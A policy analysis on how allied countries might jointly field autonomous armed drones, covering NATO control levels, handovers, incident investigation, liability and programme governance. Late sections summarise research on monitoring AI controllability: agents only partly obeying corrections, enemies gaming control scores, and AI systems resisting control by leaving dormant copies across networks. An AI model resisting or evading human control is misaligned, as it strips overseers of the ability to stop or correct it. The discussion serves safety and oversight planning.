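| 1 | Indirect receipt of sensor data | See pictures that A's station forwards |
| 2 | Direct receipt of sensor data | Watch the video as the aircraft sends it |
| 3 | Control and monitoring of the payload | Point the camera or, at a weapon station, command the weapon |
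| 4 | Control and monitoring of the aircraft, except launch and recovery | Steer it |
| 5 | Control and monitoring of launch and recovery | Get it into the air and back |

Each level is a separate permission, so a higher level does not include the ones below it. An operator with only Level 4 can steer the aircraft but cannot control anything it carries. Level 3 applies to each payload position separately, and the draft counts weapons as payload. If A grants B "Level 3" without naming the positions, B's staff may think they can control a bomb when A's staff meant only a camera.

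Under the draft, a station that controls a payload loses control of it when the station that controls the aircraft requests it. If A wants to keep control of the weapons while B flies the aircraft, A's engineers would have to make the aircraft reject B's request or put a lock on the weapons that the standard messages can't open.

The draft is unclear about how a foreign station would release a weapon. It includes a command for the system that manages weapons and other stores, but it also says that common message formats for weapons delivery do not yet exist, and it leaves weapons delivery to each aircraft's own messages. The stores command may take up to one second to arrive. The draft also says that delays vary when several systems share a connection, so B would need measured delays before it could claim that its supervisor's veto arrives in time.

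NATO wrote the standard's requirements without reference to any country's concept of operations (its plan for how forces will use the equipment). NATO acknowledges that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", and that the standard does not address how skilled the operators must be. The first edition of NATO's airworthiness standard for drones also omits crew competence, so a country could comply with both standards and still put an untrained operator in charge of a partner's aircraft.

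Engineers can check a control station against a validation guide that accompanies the standard, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Under the draft, safety regulators are also expected to certify combinations of one country's aircraft with another's station, and the draft suggests certifying the likely ones in advance. Three national versions of the aircraft and three national stations make nine pairs, six of which combine equipment from different countries. The partners could save work by certifying only the pairs they intend to use and blocking the rest.

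### Handing over the aircraft in flight

Suppose country A's operator has to pass control of an aircraft to country B. Under the draft, B's station sends a request that specifies the level, the payload position, and whether B wants to control or only monitor. The aircraft grants or denies the request. A's station can give up control, or B's can take it by sending an override. Messages identify the country that owns the aircraft, and the identity number of each aircraft and station starts with a country code. But no field in the request, the reply or the identity message specifies a rule on human control.

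Whose rule applies after the handover depends on where the partners put it. If A's rule is in the aircraft's settings file, the aircraft still waits for approval, whoever is at the controls. B's operator, trained to step in only when something looks wrong, may wait for the strike without realizing that it needs approval. B could lose the target, but the delay won't kill anyone by mistake.

A handover in the other direction is more dangerous. B's aircraft strikes if its operator stays silent. An operator from A, trained that silence means "hold", takes over the aircraft, sees a lorry he is unsure about, and spends half a minute checking it against a map of ambulance routes. Meanwhile, the aircraft strikes the lorry. Both crews followed their training and the stations exchanged every message correctly, but A's operator took part in a strike that A's rule forbids.

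If A's operator approves a target just before passing the aircraft to B, B's operator may never have seen that target. A's rule doesn't cover whether the approval remains valid after a change of operator. B requires a working veto, but the supervisor can't use it without knowing that a strike is under way.

The lost-link plan, which sets what the aircraft does if it loses its radio link, can also stay in force after the handover. Under the draft, planners choose this plan before the mission. A's planners may have let approved strikes continue, whereas B requires the aircraft to break off. If the link fails after the handover and nobody has loaded a new plan, the aircraft would continue an approved strike under A's plan even though B is in command.

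The partners should therefore agree on a handover procedure and build it into the aircraft:

1. The aircraft stops any attack that it can still stop and cancels unused approvals.
2. The new operator's screen shows what the aircraft will do if the operator stays silent, and the operator confirms it.
3. The new station loads or confirms the lost-link plan.
4. The aircraft enables weapons only if both countries have authorised that operator to use them.

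When two rules conflict, the aircraft should apply the restrictions of both, so B's operator would have to approve each strike from A's aircraft and keep a working link until impact. Software could do this automatically by using the country codes to detect when the owner and the controller differ. The procedure takes time, and some targets will escape during a handover. The partners could reduce the delay during an attack by handing over control before it begins.

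### How two systems that passed their tests can fail together

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, illustrates the problem with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. One identifies the object as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents the munitions from contacting anyone, and their batteries are running low.

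Each munition might have passed its own tests, because those tests didn't cover what to do when another munition classifies the same vehicle differently. Suppose each mistakes 1 per cent of friendly vehicles for enemy ones and fails to recognise 10 per cent of enemy tanks. If their errors are independent, their joint error rates depend heavily on the rule that combines their classifications.

| Rule | Friendly vehicles attacked | Enemy tanks missed |
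|---|---|---|
| Strike if either identifies an enemy | 1.99% | 1% |
| Strike only if both do | 0.01% | 19% |

If nobody chooses a rule and each munition attacks based on its own classification, the pair in effect follows the first rule. Together they attack almost twice as many friendly vehicles as either would alone, though neither has become less accurate. A might prefer the second rule and B the first, and both could defend their choice. If the two munitions were trained on the same images, requiring agreement will protect friendly troops less than the table suggests.

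Exchanging correct messages can also make systems overconfident. NATO's draft defines fusion as blending information from several sources so that the origin of each item is "no longer apparent". Suppose software on A's aircraft estimates a 70 per cent probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher and reports this to B's headquarters. B's software fuses the report with others that add nothing and sends back "launcher, 70 per cent". If A's software started from even odds and treats this as independent evidence, its estimate rises to about 84 per cent. This would trigger an alert set at 80 per cent without any new evidence. The partners can prevent this by attaching the original source to every report and ignoring repeats.

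Human crews avoid many such conflicts through shared training and by talking to each other. Autonomous systems need advance instructions for handling these conflicts, as CNAS pointed out when it released the study. The study recommends behavioural standards that specify how systems should act around one another, such as how to keep out of each other's line of fire. It also recommends that programmes share simulation tools so that developers find conflicts early, and that testers certify systems as compatible before they are deployed together.

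Those recommendations address the American armed services, which answer to one department and one national policy. A behavioural standard for A, B and C would be harder to write because it would have to include a human-control rule. "Break off if the two aircraft disagree" is a technical instruction, but it also sets how much doubt is enough to stop a strike. Inconsistent vocabulary could be another obstacle. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, executives who sell autonomous technology complained that American companies use "autonomy" for anything from help for an operator to fully independent machines. The executives have a commercial interest in common standards, but their complaint fits the confusion between American and French definitions.

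### What the messages leave out

The draft of STANAG 4586 lists well over a hundred messages, from engine commands to the aircraft's lights. No message title mentions a model version or a confidence score. The aircraft reports its type, owner and tail number to B's station, but these don't show whether A retrained the recognition model last night. If B accepted A's approval for one version only, B's operator may take over an aircraft that the approval doesn't cover.

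Manufacturers can add private messages, and an aircraft can display its own windows on a foreign station's screen. Country A could use such a window to show country B's operator the model's version and its confidence in each target. However, the draft specifies that the station's own software cannot use what appears there. B therefore couldn't program its station to reject an unapproved version or flag targets with low confidence unless A and B also agreed on a private message.

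Even an agreed message could mislead if the two countries' confidence scores mean different things. Suppose A's model is right 97 times in 100 when it reports 90 per cent confidence, while B's model is right 80 times in 100 at the same score. An operator who trusts every score of 90 per cent will accept three wrong identifications in 100 from A's aircraft and 20 in 100 from B's. The partners should exchange scores together with the measured error rate for each range of scores and the conditions in which they measured it.

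The standard partly covers limits on use. A station can define areas and send the aircraft constraints on an activity, such as doing it only between two points on the route. But these limits come from whichever station is planning the mission, and the owning country has not locked them. If A forbids strikes near a town, A should put that limit where B's station can't change it and have B's operator confirm it at the handover. A newer edition or a separate agreement may fill some of these gaps, so the partners should check the texts in force before writing their own messages.

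### Whether AI strains alliances

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) predicts political difficulties that better messages would not remove. Some allies would have AI and others would not, which could divide an alliance, leaving the better-equipped countries resentful and the others with less to contribute. A similar division arose in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and little training in their use, so a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign.

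Data could also divide allies. Training a model may take large amounts of raw data, but countries usually share only finished intelligence reports. If allies pool their raw data, an enemy can corrupt it by breaking into the least protected network, and the damage may spread to every model trained on the pooled data.

Lin-Greenberg also expected faster warfare to leave allies less time to consult before they act. Allies might also disagree about whether to trust an AI system's output. In a 2018 survey that the article cites, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. This is weak evidence of what would happen in operations, since the survey measured the public's trust in AI generally, and commanders may judge a particular system by its record. Public opinion probably matters more when a government must decide whether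 to let an ally operate from its territory. The article reports that 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and both countries host large American forces.

An enemy could add to the mistrust by faking a commander's orders or a video of an ally's leader threatening to leave the alliance. Multinational staffs may be easier to fool because their members don't know one another's procedures well. In 2019, criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and persuaded an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

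Lin-Greenberg thought allies could overcome these obstacles, partly through formal agreements on data, and experience since 2020 supports that view to some extent. Australia, Britain and the United States exchanged AI models during the AUKUS trials, so secrecy does not rule out sharing. But those three countries have shared intelligence closely for decades, and a trial puts far less pressure on them than a war in which one ally's data has just led to a mistaken strike. Two years after the first of those trials, *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (Wasser and Wallin, 2025) still urged countries to establish the foundations of interoperability for AI. NATO has not published the certification standard it promised.

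The partners can reduce the time pressure by agreeing in advance which targets, areas and levels of confidence justify a strike, leaving commanders less to negotiate when a target appears. Keeping such an agreement current is harder. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, write that countries buy platforms over decades, while AI models may change within hours. They recommend a demonstration between 2027 and 2029 of incremental certification, in which assessors approve changes step by step. Until that works, A's model could change several times while B's officials are still studying the version they agreed to use.

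## Detecting, stopping and investigating failures across borders

Sooner or later, some version of the shared model will make a serious mistake, whichever authority approved it. A, B and C will then need to know who can stop the aircraft and who can see the evidence. They may not agree that anything went wrong, because each country judges the aircraft by its own rules.

### What counts as a failure

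A malfunction happens when part of the system doesn't do what its designers specified, such as when a radio stops working, a model file arrives corrupted, or a bomb drops without a command. All three countries will call that a failure, and engineers can look for the broken part.

At other times the aircraft works as designed, but outside its operating envelope. Suppose engineers trained and tested the recognition model on dry roads. B flies the aircraft after heavy snow, and the model labels a snow-covered ambulance as a military truck. No part is broken, so either B's commanders have to keep the aircraft out of snow, or the engineers have to train and test a model that works in those conditions.

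The partners' different rules also produce events that would not appear in any maintenance record. If B's aircraft destroys a tank because the supervisor raised no objection, B records a success. But if one of A's operators had the controls after a handover, A records the same strike as one that no person approved. Engineers can't repair this mismatch, so officials have to change the settings, the handover procedure or the rule.

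A single recognition error inside the envelope doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. If the partners accepted an error rate of 1 per cent, they approved a system that mislabels one lorry in 100, though each error may still kill the driver. The duty to report therefore shouldn't depend on diagnosing the failure. It could cover any event in which the system harmed or nearly harmed someone it should not have, or broke a rule of any country whose forces, aircraft or territory were involved. Investigators can establish the cause later, and may find several. When an American missile destroyed a British aircraft in 2003, they found a malfunction, a system poorly matched to its conditions, and rules that the two allies judged differently.

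### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot missile battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

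The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), thought the Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter. The Patriot computer identifies missiles partly by how they fly. The criteria were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, not the threat known to exist in Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

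The Tornado should have identified itself anyway. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

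The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. This raises a concern about A's rule, which relies on a person approving each strike. The crew had four times the 15 seconds that A's officials chose, but almost no information to check the symbol against.

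American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but listed those rules among the causes because they did not adequately protect friendly aircraft.

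On 2 April, 11 days after the first shootdown, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reported. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

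The board still judged Patriot a substantial success at its main job. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the batteries worked largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, and in Iraq they faced those nine missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,500 flights. Testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without an error, more than the coalition flew, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than that.

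The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted air-defence systems to share what they detect, and the encrypted identification system to be properly repaired. That system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board hoped to apply these lessons to MEADS, Patriot's planned successor, which American and European companies were developing together.

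The British inquiry made 12 recommendations. The ones the Ministry of Defence published include research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails, closer coordination over airspace, and sending the full report to the American investigators. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added a check of every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. None of the published recommendations was for the US Army to narrow its criteria, because Britain had no power to require that. British liaison officers could only follow up on what the Americans did, even though the coalition had a combined headquarters that included senior British officers. A, B and C would not have such a headquarters.

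### The A400M crash of 2015

The crash of an Airbus A400M transport aircraft shows what happens when several countries own the same faulty product. On 9 May 2015, a new A400M built for Turkey took off from Seville on a test flight with six Airbus employees on board. Three of its four engines stopped responding normally to the throttles. When the crew reduced power, those engines fell to idle and stayed there, according to Airbus's description of the investigators' preliminary findings (*Investigators say engines stuck in 'flight idle' on crashed A400M*, Australian Aviation, 2015). The aircraft crashed near the airport, killing four of the six people on board.

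Each engine's computer on the A400M needed a small file of calibration data unique to that engine. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts from a confidential report that Spain's military investigators completed in 2017. A software installation had failed and wiped the files for three engines, and the next upload did not restore them. The engine-makers had warned Airbus and the European civil regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could erase this data without alerting technicians. The investigators found the response to that warning inadequate.

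Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* (2015) reported that the cockpit would not warn the crew until the aircraft was 400 feet up. Regulators had accepted this because a failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. Once the aircraft was airborne, its engine computers apparently worked as designed. Their automatic response was meant to keep a problem in one engine from causing more damage. One person who knew the project told Reuters that nobody had imagined three engines failing in this way. A malfunction on the ground had put the computers in conditions their designers had not planned for.

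A shared recognition model has the same weakness, because one bad file can reach every aircraft. Operators could easily compare each file's digital fingerprint with the approved one before take-off and ground any aircraft whose file doesn't match.

Britain, Germany, Turkey, Spain and Malaysia grounded their A400Ms. France, which had half of the 12 aircraft then in service, kept flying but limited itself to its most urgent flights. A French officer said there were "no facts compelling us" to ground them, according to DW's *Britain, Germany, and Turkey ground Airbus A400s* (2015). Both choices were defensible because nobody yet knew the cause, and Britain, with two aircraft, had less to lose than France by waiting.

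Agence France-Presse's *Britain, Germany and Turkey ground A400 military planes* (2015) reported that Spain's defence minister urged the other countries not to draw "hasty conclusions". But Spanish authorities suspended flights by new aircraft awaiting delivery, according to Airbus Defence and Space's *A400M accident update number 2*. Because Airbus assembled the aircraft in Seville, the suspension affected every country waiting for one.

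The evidence also stayed in Spain. On 19 May Airbus asked all operators to check their engine control units, but it could not yet test its theory against the flight recorder because a Spanish judge was keeping the data secret, according to DW's *Airbus orders A400M engine checks* (2015). The investigators released their first findings on 2 June. Airbus then saw no reason for any operator to keep its aircraft grounded, but the RAF wanted more data and had to seek it through the Spanish investigators, as AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reported.

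The RAF decided on 15 June to resume flying its A400Ms. Dunne (2015), a British minister, told Parliament in *A400M Aircraft* that the certification bodies had endorsed the remedies and that the RAF's own duty holder had considered them along with other evidence. Germany's aircraft did not fly again until 14 July. The two countries had relied on much of the same certification evidence but decided separately when to resume flying.

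### From the first sign to the return to service

The invented partners would go through a similar sequence, but they can agree on most of it in advance. They first have to notice the fault, which is easier if they pool their reports, and this is the best reason for a shared register of incidents and near misses. Suppose the model normally mislabels one ambulance in 100, each of the three countries' aircraft see 100 ambulances a month, and each country counts three errors in the same month. Any one country would see three or more errors by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so it might reasonably do nothing. Together they have nine errors where they expected three, and nine or more would happen by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

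However, the countries won't notice errors equally often. A's operators examine every target before a strike, while B's supervisor may examine four in 20, so B could report about a fifth as many errors from the same model. Comparing only the number of reports would make B's fleet look safer.

Stopping the aircraft then takes both the authority to suspend its use and the technical means to do so, and a country can have one without the other. A's minister may order A's fleet to land, but if B's station is controlling one of the aircraft, the order has to go through B. The country that runs the update server may be able to disable every copy of the model without having the right to. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration accept that someone must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but that doesn't entitle an ally to do it. The partners should name who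 can abort a strike, ground an aircraft, suspend a fleet and withdraw a model version, including who does each job outside working hours.

The first notice to the other partners has to go out before anyone knows the cause. The second Patriot shootdown came 11 days after the Tornado's, while Britain took 14 months to publish its findings on the Tornado. A useful notice would give the model's fingerprint, the conditions, what happened and what the sender has done about it. Without a shared command, the notice could be held up waiting for a security officer to clear it for release, or reach B's procurement office but not B's squadron. The partners should clear a standard form in advance and send each notice to both the procurement office and the squadron.

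The logs may disappear before anyone asks for them. Investigators will need the pictures the model received, its labels and confidence scores, the settings file, the state of the radio link, and a record of what the operator saw and did. The partners' clocks also need to agree, because if A's runs four seconds ahead of B's, investigators may not be able to tell whether B's veto came before the bomb left the aircraft. B may refuse to release its recordings because they reveal its sensors and tactics, or a court may seize them. The partners could have each aircraft automatically save a sealed copy of its logs after any reportable event, and agree beforehand which parts everyone may open.

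The Tornado inquiries are a good model for cross-border investigations. British and American teams worked in parallel and shared information openly. The British board had access to witness statements from both countries and acknowledged that it could not have reconstructed the event so accurately without the US Army's help. National law can make such cooperation harder. In 2019 Spain's defence ministry refused to release the report on a 2017 fighter crash because a court case was still open. Ministerio de Defensa's *Resolución derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2019) cites a decree that sends such reports to Spain's military chiefs, to courts that ask for them and to the relevant flight-safety organisations. The list does not mention foreign governments that own the same aircraft. A founding agreement should give partners a right to the technical evidence even during a prosecution,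 as far as each country's law permits.

After country A's engineers correct a faulty model, country C's spare drives may still hold the old version, and a technician may load it months later. Every partner therefore has to confirm that it has withdrawn the faulty version. Country B also has to check whether the correction works with its own camera.

The engineers can't retest the model with the pictures that revealed the fault, because they have probably trained the new version on them. They need fresh pictures. The partners can again pool their results if they all test the same version.

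Each country then returns its fleet to service on its own date, as the A400M users did. For some weeks, country A may fly the new version while country B flies the old one. An aircraft should therefore block a handover to any country that has not cleared the version on board.

### When A stops flying and B is in combat

At noon, country A's evaluators discover that in low evening sun the model labels 30 of 100 ambulances as military trucks. A grounds its fleet within the hour. Country B's aircraft are protecting troops under attack, and sunset is six hours away. On a typical day, B attacks 60 vehicles, 45 with tracks and 15 with wheels.

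Under a stop that binds everyone, A's decision would also ground B's aircraft. B would lose all 60 attacks to prevent errors that affect wheeled vehicles at dusk, and its troops might die for lack of support. A could use this power to end a battle it disapproved of, as Britain feared others could do by switching off its F-35s. An enemy who forged the command would ground three air forces. A's evaluators might also hesitate to report a mere suspicion if doing so could strand an ally in combat. If a fault is so bad that no commander could work around it, B will usually ground its own aircraft anyway, so the binding stop would matter mainly when B disagreed.

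A national stop with a duty to notify avoids this. A lands its aircraft and tells B why, and B decides for itself. The danger is that B keeps flying into the evening with a fault it knows about. A tired officer in B may read "recognition anomaly in some lighting" and file it. The notice should give the figure of 30 in 100 and the sun angle, and a named officer in B should have to reply within a few hours and say what B will do. B could not then claim ignorance if lawyers later examined its responsibility for a strike. A could also abuse the duty by warning B about everything to protect itself, until B stopped reading the warnings.

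With an automatic restriction, A's notice would switch every aircraft to a narrower envelope that the partners had already tested. In low sun, the aircraft would attack a wheeled vehicle only if a person approved the strike. B would keep its 45 attacks on tracked vehicles. Unless the other 15 vehicles all appeared at once, B could still attack them if its supervisors spent 15 seconds on each, which would take less than four minutes a day.

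This would be the best default for recognition faults, but A might draw the boundary in the wrong place, since the model may also fail at dawn or in dust. An enemy who learned of the restriction could move troops by lorry at dusk. A could also use a series of supposed faults to impose its approval rule on B. To limit that, each restriction could lapse after 48 hours unless A shared its test records. B's commander could also lift a restriction for B's aircraft by signing a record that goes to the other partners. The partners could reserve a binding stop for a short list of faults, such as weapons that release without a command.

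### Who pays

Defence agreements usually try to keep allies from suing each other. Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, members waive many claims against one another for damage to military property and for the injury or death of service members on duty. If a visiting force on duty injures a civilian in the host country, the host handles the claim. If one visiting country is solely responsible, it pays 75 per cent and the host pays 25 per cent. If several visiting countries are responsible and the host is not, the visiting countries pay equal shares and the host pays half as much as each of them.

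Suppose A's and B's forces are both responsible for a training accident in an allied country, and the victims receive €10 million. A and B would pay €4 million each, and the host country would pay €2 million. But these arrangements do not apply to war damage in hostilities covered by the North Atlantic Treaty, so they would not settle who pays for an ambulance that B destroys in such a war.

American agreements on joint weapons projects typically contain a similar waiver of claims for harm to the partners' own staff and property, except in cases of recklessness or gross negligence. The partners usually split the cost of outsiders' claims equally or in proportion to their contributions to the project. These clauses cover work such as joint trials. If A, B and C applied the proportional rule to combat, and A had paid for half the programme, A would owe half the compensation for a veto-mode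 strike that its own rule forbids. The three countries should state in their agreement that each pays the compensation for its own operations.

Waiving claims between partners makes investigations easier because an engineer can admit a mistake without exposing their country to a bill from its allies. It also reduces a supplier country's financial incentive to prevent faults. The partners could offset this by sharing the cost of correcting the common model and charging each country for faults in its own settings or retrained versions. They should also bar compensation claims for stops ordered in good faith. Otherwise, one country might keep flying for fear of having to pay for its partner's lost missions.

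Contracts with companies need equal care. Hepher reported that, after the A400M crash, Airbus and the engine-makers disagreed over who should have installed the software. Airbus relied on military rules, while the engine-makers relied on civil ones. Before the first flight, A, B and C should name the organisation that loads the model and the rules it works under.

### Graded responses to loss of control

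A planning agent can be harder to stop than an aircraft because it may acknowledge an order and then change little in its plan. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control continuously and restricting agents as it weakens. Six scores, mostly from 0 to 1, measure:

- whether the agent interprets instructions as the operator meant them;
- whether corrections change its behaviour by the intended amount;
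- how closely its beliefs match the operator's;
- how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions;
- how recently agent and operator exchanged a full update;
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently.

The lowest score sets the level of restriction, and software outside the agent enforces it.

| Lowest score | Sahoo's response | What it would mean for the armed aircraft |
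|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operation | Each country's usual rule |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | More checks and closer review | Attacks continue while staff look for the cause |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only | No weapon release |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Self-preservation, with approval for every other action | The aircraft protects itself and waits for orders |
| Below 0.2 | A safe behaviour set in advance | For example, flying home |

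In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, three of them register a target that isn't there, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, so the software limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander resets part of the belief state of the drone that did not fully comply, and the group is back to normal 22 minutes after the deception began.

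This is more useful to partners than a single off switch because small problems get small responses. The numbers are far from ready, as Sahoo acknowledges. For example, under the formula, the score falls below 0.6 once the agents have used more than 40 per cent of their budget for irreversible actions. The software then freezes the rest before giving the separate budget warning, which comes only after they have used 70 per cent.

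Partners would also have to decide which country's operator to compare the agent with. Suppose the agent and B's operator are both 70 per cent confident that a convoy is military, but A's operator is only 20 per cent confident. The agent matches B's operator exactly but differs from A's by 50 points, which might be a large enough gap to halt attacks. To share a score, the partners would need either to designate one operator or to agree to use the larger gap.

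An enemy could also manipulate the score by jamming links or planting false data, pushing the agents into a restricted level without damaging any of them. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them within approved limits. This would make the system harder to exploit, but B's crews could be surprised when A's agents stopped attacking, so the partners would have to share the limits with each other.

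Any fall below 0.6 would trigger a review of what happened, why, and who was responsible. Technical details could stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that the incident occurred and what officials did about it. Sahoo also proposes international incident reporting, modeled on aviation's, so that states don't mistake a loss of control for a deliberate attack. A, B and C could adopt both the reviews and the international reporting without accepting the scores.

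*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with disasters in which regaining control of AI would be extremely costly or impossible. The framework isn't specifically military, and a faulty drone fleet would rarely meet that definition, but partners can use its distinction between accidental loss of control and active resistance by an AI system. If people lose control by accident, for instance because several agents interact too fast to follow, automatic circuit-breakers can interrupt the agents, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If an AI system actively resists control, people need a planned series of stronger measures, and must remove the threat before relaxing any of them.

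Circuit-breakers suit countries without a shared command. If the three countries' planning agents start reacting to one another too quickly, A can disconnect its own agent without touching B's. An agent that resists control is much harder to deal with because it may have left dormant copies on all three networks. Each country would have to search its own systems, and one that refused would leave the others exposed. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with systems entrenched across borders would require countries either to coordinate or to violate one another's sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside. A, B and C would have to settle in advance who searches each network, what they must show the others, and who must approve reconnecting the agents.

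## Who decides when partners disagree or change their rules

A, B and C have to agree on stop rules, incident notices and handover procedures for as long as the aircraft flies. During that time governments will change, and their policies on human control may change too. The outcome will depend largely on terms ministers settle at the start: how partners vote on changes, who controls the design, who may sell the aircraft, and what it costs to leave.

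### Eurofighter and the price of consensus

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain run the Eurofighter Typhoon through a NATO agency that manages the contracts, but the four governments make the decisions and must all agree to every upgrade. According to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), the suggested time for a decision was 40 working days, but some key upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver.

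The four air forces flying the Typhoon used it differently. In 2008–09 the RAF flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while none of the other three reached 4,000. Britain also wanted to attack ground targets sooner than its partners did, so it upgraded its early aircraft alone. It asked industry for the work in June 2004 and declared the upgraded aircraft ready for combat in July 2008, at a cost of £119 million. A joint upgrade for later aircraft began with a request in April 2005. In 2011 auditors expected deliveries to start in June 2012 and put the forecast cost at £445 million. The two upgrades differed in content, so the differences in time and cost don't show exactly how much was due to the need for consensus. But all four countries had to agree on the use of test aircraft for the joint upgrade, and industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal.

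Brian Phillipson, a former head of the Eurofighter company, told MPs that people could hold up the programme over unrelated issues because it needed four national ratifications (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Future Aviation Capabilities*, 2024). Staff in the joint bodies also came under pressure to follow their own country's position. In the invented programme, B could hold up a correction to how the model recognises ambulances until A gave way on something else. The partners should therefore exempt safety corrections from the ordinary vote and let any country adopt one as soon as its own authority has cleared it.

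### The treaty and company behind GCAP

Britain, Italy and Japan wanted to avoid these delays in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which is meant to deliver a fighter in 2035. Under the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), signed in Tokyo in December 2023, a steering committee of the three governments directs an agency that can sign its own contracts. The governments promise not to influence the agency's staff in their duties. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company own equal shares of a joint company, Edgewing, which is the design authority, accountable for the aircraft's design and any changes to it throughout the aircraft's life.

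The convention requires unanimity to admit a new member, amend the text or dissolve the organisation. It leaves how the committee makes ordinary decisions to a further arrangement, which doesn't appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether two governments could outvote the third on, say, a change to targeting software. OCCAR, the European procurement organisation that manages the A400M, uses weighted votes for some decisions. Its treaty, published by the UK government (2025), gave each founding member ten votes and requires unanimity wherever it doesn't specify a method.

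Tim Rowntree, a former director of OCCAR, told the same MPs that a country that was alone in a long meeting felt pressure not to block the programme. He wanted the GCAP governments to accept a "responsibility to agree". Such a responsibility would help with disputes over who builds the wing, but it could be dangerous in a safety dispute, because the country holding out may be the one whose testers found the fault.

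Rowntree also expected treaty status to protect GCAP from changes of government, since a country would have to actively decide to stop supporting it. The programme still ran into funding trouble in 2026. Britain's defence investment plan was late, so the partners kept work going with a £686 million stopgap contract that ended on 30 June. Japan criticised the delay, and its prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. On 3 July the partners announced an 18-month, £4.6 billion contract for Edgewing (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). By October the company had opened the first of three planned engineering sites (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

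GCAP may also grow. Canada has agreed to become an observer, according to Shephard's *Canadian observer status reinforces GCAP’s strength in emerging ‘middle power’ bloc*. Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* reports that Edgewing's chief executive says the company can take on more industrial partners without undue delay. Any new member would bring its own policy on human control. The three governments have most influence over that policy before they vote on admission, because afterwards every amendment also needs the newcomer's consent.

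### Why France and Germany dropped their fighter

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), made up of a fighter, accompanying drones and a secure network called the combat cloud. The French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, with Airbus representing both Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted to choose suppliers and settle design questions, powers it thought a leader needed, while Airbus defended the agreed division of work.

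In June 2026 the French and German leaders gave up on the joint fighter. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) described disputes over control and technical specifications, and widely differing requirements. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had said Germany did not need a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from aircraft carriers. A German official quoted in *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (AFP, 2026) blamed the companies for the failure. Human control of weapons was not among the reported causes.

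The same official said that the network linking aircraft, drones and other equipment would continue as a European system. Much of FCAS's AI will probably run in that network, so it may need a common rule on human control more than the fighter did. The governments don't appear to have published FCAS's detailed voting or exit terms.

### Selling the aircraft and leaving the programme

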